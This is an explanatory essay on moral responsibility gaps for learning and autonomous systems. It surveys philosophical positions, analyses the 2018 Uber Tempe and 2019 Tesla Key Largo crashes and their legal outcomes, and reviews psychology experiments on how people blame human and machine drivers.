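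Danaher concedes that someone who believes strictly in deserved punishment need not see a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people with an unsatisfied desire to punish may find a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. One proposed solution is to make senior managers answer for robots as commanders answer for troops, but this also risks scapegoating. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of them. Danaher does not object to robots as such, and he notes that the gap could make others more willing to listen to people who want punishment to reduce harm rather than to repay it.

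### Choosing who answers

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that no technology can produce a responsibility gap by itself. In her view, Matthias and Sparrow write as if each technical advance led inevitably to the next, when funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what gets built. A gap would arise only if people chose to release machines that nobody understands or controls and also chose to accept that nobody answers for them. People could release such machines and still hold someone responsible for what they do.

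Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability, a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. It depends on laws, contracts, professional codes and shared expectations, all of which people can change. *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, by Johnson and Noorman, starts from the premise that humans should always be held responsible for what machines do. They want developers to decide early, while the design can still change, who is responsible for what. For instance, a recorder built into an autonomous car helps investigators work out what the human and the machine each did.

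The owner of the office tower could apply this to the lifts. The contract might require the maker to log every decision, explain any wait of more than ten minutes and pay for the losses. The maker would know these terms before selling, and could raise its price or refuse to sell. However much the lifts had learned, the owner would get an explanation, and compensation too if the parties wanted it.

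But Matthias asked whether it is just to hold the maker responsible, and an established practice can still be unjust. It is fair to demand an explanation from a company that agreed to give one, but agreeing to take the blame would not make the company guilty. Johnson also allows that people may choose badly and accept a gap in responsibility. Someone injured under that arrangement would gain little from knowing that society could have chosen differently.

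### The decision to delegate

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoë Porter (2021) offers a reason why particular people should answer for such harms. She accepts that they may lack control and knowledge when the harm happens, because delegating involves giving up some of both. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls each of the assistant's choices, but the assistant makes them on her behalf.

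The decision to delegate to a machine is made at three levels. A user or operator hands over the task, regulators approve the system for that use, and developers set the limits within which it works. Porter argues that the consequences are attributable to these people as if they had acted themselves, because the machine takes a person's place with authorisation. Having started something would not be enough on its own, since someone who starts a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

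Attributability in this sense only makes a person open to moral judgement. To decide whether the person is also to blame, Porter asks whether they were negligent, whether the assessment of the risk took account of values such as fairness, and whether the purpose of delegating justified putting others at risk. A person who fails any of these tests is blameworthy, even for a harm they did not foresee.

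In the lift case, the executive could demand reasons from the building's owner, the manufacturer and whichever authority approved the system. If the lifts save time for thousands of people and hardly ever strand anyone, their purpose probably justifies the risk and nobody is to blame. If they keep the average wait low by regularly leaving the few people on the top floors waiting, those who accepted this are to blame, although none of them foresaw this particular wait. Porter's account therefore entitles the executive to an explanation and gives a principled basis for blame, but it does not settle how much anyone should pay.

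It may also imply that too many people are to blame. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Because of shadows from the trees, the car detects the child late and prompts Jacinta to take over when she can no longer prevent a collision. On Porter's account, Jacinta needed a good moral reason to delegate the driving, and convenience would not be enough, even if she had not been negligent. But if the car is a safer driver than Jacinta, she would have put children at greater risk by driving herself. Porter considers being injured by a machine a different kind of harm, but this difference seems unlikely to outweigh a lower chance of injury.

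### More than one gap

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- a culpability gap, when a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse;
- a moral accountability gap, when people cannot explain their own decisions, like a doctor who does not know why the software reached its diagnosis;
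- a public accountability gap, when officials cannot justify a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software;
- an active responsibility gap, when those who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning is only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations, commercial secrecy and outsourcing can produce them too, sometimes with quite simple software.

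Matthias overlooked how the last gap on the list applies to the lifts. The engineers told the system to minimise overall waiting time, and apparently nobody asked how long a single person should have to wait. The engineers could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system has learned. As long as a lift was working, that rule would have prevented the half-hour wait without the engineers having to predict it.

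Each gap could have its own remedy: clearer standards of care for culpability, explainable software for moral accountability, disclosure rules for public bodies, and better training for engineers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss measures of this kind but warn against relying on any one technical or legal fix. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. This would help explain and prevent harm, but it does not determine who pays for it, and there will not always be someone to blame.

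Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are harmless. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had compared autonomous weapons to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what counts as reasonable precaution for bridges, but that this is in dispute for AI.

A more recent paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the concept is defective because writers have defined it in different ways. It proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control makes sense for the lifts, since the engineers did not know what would happen but could still have limited it.

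### Incentives in place of blame

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that we should stop looking for a responsible party and calls the issue a "nonproblem". He holds that physical and social causes determine what every agent does, human or machine, and that we hold people responsible to encourage good behaviour. The law can do that without deciding who deserves what. Under strict product liability, for instance, a manufacturer adds the expected cost of defects to the price, which may lead to better decisions about what to make and buy.

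Suppose long waits cost passengers $10 million a year across all the maker's buildings, and the five-minute rule would prevent them for $2 million. A maker that has to cover these losses will add the rule. If the waits cost only $1 million, it will leave the rule out and compensate the passengers instead. To decide, the maker needs only the kind of statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed, not a prediction of any particular wait.

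Incentives can therefore secure compensation, and prevention where it costs less than paying. They do not secure an explanation unless the law separately requires one, and they do not assign blame. The parents of the child hurt by the robot pet might take the money and still want someone to admit wrongdoing. A system designed only for results might also punish an innocent person if doing so deterred others. Hooker says that incentives must respect people's autonomy, which would rule out some such cases. Danaher says that, in practice, heavy liability may delay machines that would save lives, and that loosely organised groups can now build robots without a company that the law can hold to account.

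A legislator can adopt these incentives without accepting Hooker's view of human action. For example, they can make the lift company pay for every long wait and still blame a manager who hid a known fault.

### Blaming and punishing machines

Sparrow thinks a machine could deserve the blame in place of a human only if it could suffer in a way that moves us. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" from poor maintenance. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if we punished it and then found that it was innocent. But a machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers' lives.

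The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot need not suffer to deserve blame. The essay imagines future military robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious it was and makes the robot revise its behaviour. Human guilt also corrects errors, but machine guilt need not be painful. Blame marks an act as wrong and invites the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, so a robot capable of that acknowledgement would deserve blame for what it does within its own field. The essay concedes that disabling a robot that feels no pain may not strictly count as punishment, but argues that it could still express condemnation and teach other robots. It would mainly lack the satisfaction of hurting someone, which the essay does not count as a moral good.

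The lifts already change their behaviour after a bad result, although they detect delays rather than wrongdoing. If the aim is correction, repairing the machine may work just as well as blaming it. The essay acknowledges that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, with no need for punishment. A language model readily apologises when a user criticises it, but it may make the same mistake with the next user unless a developer changes the model.

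Blaming a machine may therefore help with prevention and give people a way to express condemnation. It provides no compensation, since a machine owns nothing. It could also protect the people who deserve blame. Danaher warns that manufacturers might make robots look more human so that the public blames the robots instead of the manufacturers. Johnson, discussing the roboticist Thomas Hellström, points out that people's inclination to hold robots responsible does not show that robots are responsible.

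In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect such disputes to an older disagreement about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should matter in a theory of responsibility. Sparrow's test depends heavily on our feelings towards the one we punish, while the essay in The Gradient gives more weight to what blame achieves. Porter leaves open the possibility that a future machine that had learned to act for others' sake could bear a small share of responsibility with the humans who delegated to it.

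### The premises that survive

The second premise is false, so the argument fails. The engineers could have limited the wait without predicting it, which shows that people can have some control over a machine even when they cannot predict what it will do. The third premise is true only in a narrower form. Nobody can predict every action of a machine that keeps learning, but its makers can often foresee what kinds of harm it may do and roughly how often. If the machine stops learning before release, they can also find out more about its behaviour by testing it more.

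The first premise holds for blame. It would be unjust to blame a maker that took proper care and had good reason to accept the risk, so there will be some harms for which nobody deserves blame. The premise does not hold for a duty to explain or to pay, because society can assign those duties in advance. The fifth premise describes a choice as a necessity, since the building's owner could buy lifts that run on a fixed program.

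The fourth premise is often true. Matthias observed that if a human expert could watch over every machine, nobody would need the machine. Companies have nevertheless put people in test cars to watch the software drive. If such a person cannot realistically intervene in time, her presence gives the public someone to blame without increasing anyone's control over the car.

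## Two crashes with a human supervisor, Tempe 2018 and Key Largo 2019

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed. Thirteen months later, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

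Neither supervisor was watching the road, but the legal outcomes were very different. Vasquez received the only criminal penalty for the Tempe crash. In the Key Largo case, a jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system. At 9.58 pm, the system had been in control for 19 minutes, and the car was travelling in the right-hand lane of a lit road at just under the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any marked crossing.

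| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
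| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round; the system withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

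The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. As a result, although she was walking steadily across the road, the software did not place her in the car's path until the last second and a half before impact. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a marked crossing only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

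A deliberate design choice kept the car from braking hard. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber intended this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The car gave Vasquez no warning when that second began, and it covered roughly 19 of the remaining 22 metres before the second ended.

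The software then allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision. By that point nothing could prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently. A human driver who sees she cannot stop in time still brakes as hard as she can, because a slower impact does less harm.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a broadly similar result with a real car and a dummy.

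### What the safety driver was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The backup driver's explanations changed. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. She also said her own phone was in her purse. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Marc Green, a human factors specialist, says in his critique *Death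 By Uber 1* that Uber's test protocol required her to follow those messages. If so, Uber was responsible for part of the distraction. The NTSB, however, concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The driver might not have noticed her 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still finishing a bend, but would have had a clear view of her once the road straightened at 3.9 seconds. The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

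### Uber's share

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, though he had no experience in safety management.

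Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Through these checks, it caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever looked at a recording of Vasquez. Green, citing an article in *Wired*, reports that only days before the crash, one supervisor had urged the company to bring back the second person.

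Uber also knew that people cross roads wherever they like. Its drivers trained with motorised dummies that stepped out away from crossings, and they routinely met pedestrians who did the same. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Yet its software had no provision for a pedestrian who meant to cross away from a crossing. The system's failure to cope with such pedestrians was foreseeable, and the company relied on one unsupervised employee to make up for it. The death therefore differs from the harms Matthias had in mind, which nobody could have foreseen.

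Arizona had no special requirements for companies that tested with a person in the car, and the NTSB counted the state's lack of oversight as another contributing factor. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that indicated impairment. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crossing, but a brick pattern there looked like a path. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

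### The charge and the plea

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. The decision came eight months before the board adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*.

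Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. He also ordered her to pay restitution, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone.

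### Why people watch automation poorly

Vasquez had driven the same 11-mile loop in automated mode 73 times. Research summarised by the NTSB suggests that such experience makes people worse at supervising. People who monitor an automated system tend to stop checking it once it has worked well for a while, which researchers call automation complacency. They have observed it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and it contributed to the grounding of a passenger ship. Supervisors also detect failures less reliably when failures are rare.

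Better software can make crashes more frequent if it leaves the supervisor less alert, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car's software fails once every 1,000 miles, and a busy, alert supervisor misses one failure in 100. One failure then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it fails once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor now has almost nothing to do and misses one failure in five. One failure now goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. To make the combination safer than it was at first, the company would have to improve the software further or keep the supervisor alert.

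Even a supervisor who notices a problem may be unprepared to deal with it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot then raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. Research shows that pilots' awareness usually declines as automation increases and that their skills fade with disuse. The crew had more than four minutes to recover, while the alarm in Tempe sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

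Supervisors cannot will themselves to stay as alert in the seventieth uneventful hour as in the first, so they deserve little blame for a slow reaction or a wandering mind. They deserve more blame for putting on a television show, because they can choose not to. From this evidence, a company can also know in advance that its supervisors will miss some failures. If it relies on them anyway, it is responsible for checking how well they watch and for giving the car another way to stop.

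### A moral crumple zone or a neglected duty

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, and the substitute the operators relied on misled them.

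After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, most of the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish suggests this was partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the software error. But within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver, Vasquez, could face charges. Television stations then repeatedly showed the footage of Vasquez looking down.

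The prosecution saw a simple case of neglect. Vasquez "had one job and one job only", the prosecutor told the judge, which was to watch the road. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has. The facts largely support this view. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, knew about the ban on phones and could have braked at any time. The difficulty of staying vigilant limited her control, but she made this problem much worse by choosing to stream a show.

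Green argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by describing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the probable cause. This goes too far, since a general human weakness does not excuse everything a particular person does. But the NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". An employer has to expect the typical effects of a job it designed, so it is hard to see why the employee's part in the crash should rank so far above the employer's.

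The changes Uber made after the crash show that it could have given the driver more support. It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. New cameras alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking and changed its own software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. In a simulation by Uber, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact.

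Porter and colleagues say that a role should be achievable with the available support, and by that standard Uber gave Vasquez a poorly designed role. That reduces her blame but does not remove it, because she did not seriously try to perform the role. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore describes the distribution of penalties better than it describes Vasquez herself. She deserved some blame, but she was the only person who had to answer in criminal court for a death that many people at Uber had contributed to.

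### The Key Largo crash

Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, and Tesla told owners to stay attentive and be ready to take over. The name may have suggested something more capable. In its report on Tempe, the NTSB listed Autopilot as one of several brand names that can add to public confusion about what a car can do. The agency had found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. It then recommended that six makers of driver-assistance systems find better ways to detect inattentive drivers.

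On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on a two-lane road with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, the car passed a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into the two pedestrians. Other accounts put the speed at 62 mph. As in Tempe, the equipment detected what was ahead, but neither the car nor the driver acted in time. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

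Benavides Leon was 22. The representative of her estate sued Tesla in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, and Angulo also became a plaintiff. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to expect too much of it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

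In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee responsible for most of the rest. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and a further $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The punitive award was against Tesla alone. The damages figures come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by Electrek.

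The award was still $243 million after the post-trial proceedings, when Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

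The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $130 million. They say that Florida law sets this limit and that very large awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March.

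In a press release, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues more broadly that punitive damages are for wrongdoing and that the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But a company that bears a third of the fault for a crash may still have acted in a way that deserves punishment, even if the driver who bears the other two thirds was only careless for a moment. The foundation's stronger argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Whether that is true depends on what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers and what it encouraged them to believe.

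### Why the outcomes differed

The type of court explains much of the difference. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury needs only to find that a claim is more likely true than not, and it can divide fault by percentages. The Miami jury could therefore put most of the responsibility on McGee and still make Tesla pay. No civil jury assigned a percentage to Uber, because the company settled with Herzberg's family. Comparing the Florida verdict with the Arizona plea therefore makes the two companies' responsibility look more different than it may have been.

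But the type of court cannot explain why only Vasquez was charged over the Tempe crash, because criminal law allows prosecutors to charge a company as well as its employee. Polk may have thought that Uber's failings did not amount to a crime, or that she could not prove they did, but she did not explain her reasons in her letter.

Vasquez was an employee and McGee a customer, and this difference also mattered. Uber trained Vasquez on the system's limitations and told her that her job was to make up for them. Her trust in the car probably came from dozens of uneventful trips. McGee had bought a product, and the seller's claims could shape what he expected it to do. Only his case gave a jury reason to consider whether marketing had created a false predictive expectation.

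In other respects, employment should have increased the company's share of the blame. Uber chose its driver's hours and route, decided that she would work alone and had a camera pointed at her face. Tesla had much less control over McGee. Being a customer does not protect a driver from prosecution. A Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, according to NHPR, and prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022.

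The effect of the date is harder to judge. The crashes were only 13 months apart, but Polk made her decision in 2019 and the Florida jury reached its verdict in 2025. By then, jurors had had years to hear about the failures of automated cars, and the Tempe crash may have changed what people expected of such cars. The cases also differ in their states, companies and victims. Herzberg was crossing a road illegally, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were beside a parked car. Two cases cannot show how much each difference mattered, so researchers have to invent crashes that differ in only one respect and ask people whom they blame.

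## Experiments on whom people blame

Psychologists who study blame usually give people a short written account of a harm, such as a crash with either a human or a machine driving, and ask how much blame each party deserves. People blame the machine less than the human in some experiments and more in others. Much of this variation comes from whether the story includes a second party to blame, and from the exact question the researchers asked.

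### How people arrive at blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposed the Path Model of Blame, which breaks the judgement into steps. A person first notices that an event violated a norm and asks whether someone caused it. If nobody did, she may be sad or angry, but she has no one to blame. If someone did, she asks whether he acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, she considers his reasons and blames him little if they justify it. If it was unintentional, she considers whether he had a duty to prevent the event and whether he was able to.

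In Tempe, for instance, the safety driver did not intend anyone's death, but she had a duty to watch the road and could have braked. The model therefore predicts that people would blame her substantially, but would not blame a passenger asleep in the back of a driverless taxi, who has no duty to prevent a crash and no way to do so.

Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from the judgement that an act was wrong. People can call an act "just wrong" without explaining themselves, but someone who blames a person must be ready to give grounds, such as that the person knew of the danger. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the model, adds that communities set standards for good grounds because unfounded blame harms everyone involved. Some experiments on driverless cars measure blame and others measure judgements of the act, so their results are not always comparable.

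The model is better at predicting who gets more blame than how much each party gets. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, and also asked them about each party's causal role, duty and capacity. When those answers ranked one party above another, people gave it at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. When the answers ranked two parties equally, people gave them shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

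### Cars with one driver and cars with two

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020) describes hypothetical cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and corrects mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine. Software drives Uber's test car while a human watches, whereas some other systems let a human drive but take over in an emergency.

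Participants read two stories in which the car kills a pedestrian. In one, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerves. In the other, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to step in, so both have erred. The participants, 786 in the first study and 779 in the second, were US residents recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. They rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings followed the same pattern, so the researchers combined them.

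These are the average ratings for the story in which nobody steers away from the pedestrian. The figures for a sole driver come from the second study and the others from the first.

| Who controls the car | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, machine watches | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, human watches | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, human watches | 74 and 74 | |
| Machine drives, machine watches | | 68 and 69 |
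| Human alone | 76 | |
| Machine alone | | 76 |

People were willing to blame a machine. A machine driving alone got the same rating as a human driving alone. When only the machine erred, by swerving into the pedestrian, it scored 84 and the human who had been driving safely scored 19. The machine's rating fell substantially only when a human had erred too, while the human's rating hardly changed.

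Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, both before and after reading about the crash, so low expectations of the machine do not explain why it was blamed less. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine. In a third study, with 973 people, the driver had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and the machine was no longer blamed less than the human.

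The ratings also depart from the Path Model in one respect. Participants gave the occupant of a fully driverless car about 33 points for a crash he could not have prevented, and gave 36 to the makers of an ordinary car whose human driver had hit someone. Some people apparently hold a person partly responsible just for getting into a driverless car.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car had failed, and suggested that safety regulation might have to compensate. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver, but it was not lenient with Tesla.

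Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed the machine more than the human driver. Each story had a single driver, and each participant read only about humans or only about machines. The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317. Both studies included crashes in simple situations and in complex ones that demanded more skill, and the second added novel situations that a driver would rarely have met. A drunk person jumping in front of the car, for instance, may be harder for a human, who reacts slowly, while a machine may have more trouble with a stationary vehicle that it can pass only by illegally crossing the central line.

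People blamed the machine more than a human driver in both novel and complex situations. The researchers had thought people might be stricter with a machine in complex situations but make allowances for it in novel ones. The second study was inconclusive for simple situations. The difference in blame between human and machine was small, and the kind of situation mattered much more. Across both kinds of driver, average blame in the second study was about 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones.

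Participants also thought a machine was more likely to make a mistake and the same situations were harder for it. Under the Path Model, a driver with less capacity to avoid a crash should get less blame, so the extra blame must have another source. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving. If so, participants had a higher normative expectation of the machine than of a human driver, although their predictive expectation was lower. However, the study did not measure standards directly, and participants judged the likelihood of a mistake only after reading about a series of crashes.

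A third group of researchers asked people to judge the act rather than the driver. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, showed people in Germany sketches of a vehicle that could not avoid a crash by braking or swerving. It either hit an obstacle and killed the person inside, or killed one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the action from 1, "very reprehensible", to 6, "very justifiable". The 360 participants gave a human driver's actions an average of 3.64 and an autonomous vehicle's 3.18. They rated the human's actions higher whether the vehicle killed the person inside or the pedestrians, and however many pedestrians were on the road.

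In a second experiment with 755 people, some participants read about an autonomous vehicle whose driving system was named Alina, and the text then referred to it only by that name. The human driver scored 3.39, Alina 3.11 and the unnamed vehicle 2.86, so the name closed almost half of the gap between the vehicle and the driver. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less...*, studied only 31 people playing an air-traffic game. Players accepted more of the blame for failures when their artificial partner had a human face and voice and a low rank. Both results suggest that manufacturers could influence such judgements through design, as Danaher feared, though neither experiment measured blame for the manufacturer.

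The driving experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate drivers who acted alone from cases where a human and a machine shared the car. Franklin, Mayer and their colleagues described a driver with no one to share the blame. People judged a machine in that position somewhat more harshly than a human, or about equally in Awad's ratings of sole drivers. The machine received less blame than the human only when both had failed in the same car and participants rated them side by side. People may therefore hold a machine to a stricter standard when it drives alone, yet blame it less than a careless human in the same car.

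*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) supports part of this explanation. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. But this trade-off worked in both directions, whereas in Awad's studies a machine's error did little to reduce the blame on the human. Putting Franklin's difficult situations into a car with two drivers would test the explanation more directly.

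### Whether robots should sacrifice one to save four

People may also want machines to act differently from humans. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, tested this with a dilemma in which an agent can save four people by sacrificing one. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought the sacrifice was wrong when a robot made it than when a human did. People blamed a human considerably more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot only slightly more.

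Under the Path Model, the difference would come from which reasons people accept as excuses. Reluctance to kill may excuse a human who does nothing, but does not seem to excuse a robot. A later study of a military drone strike that put a child at risk found a different asymmetry. According to Gall and Stanton, people blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The study's researchers suggested that people are less likely to see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command.

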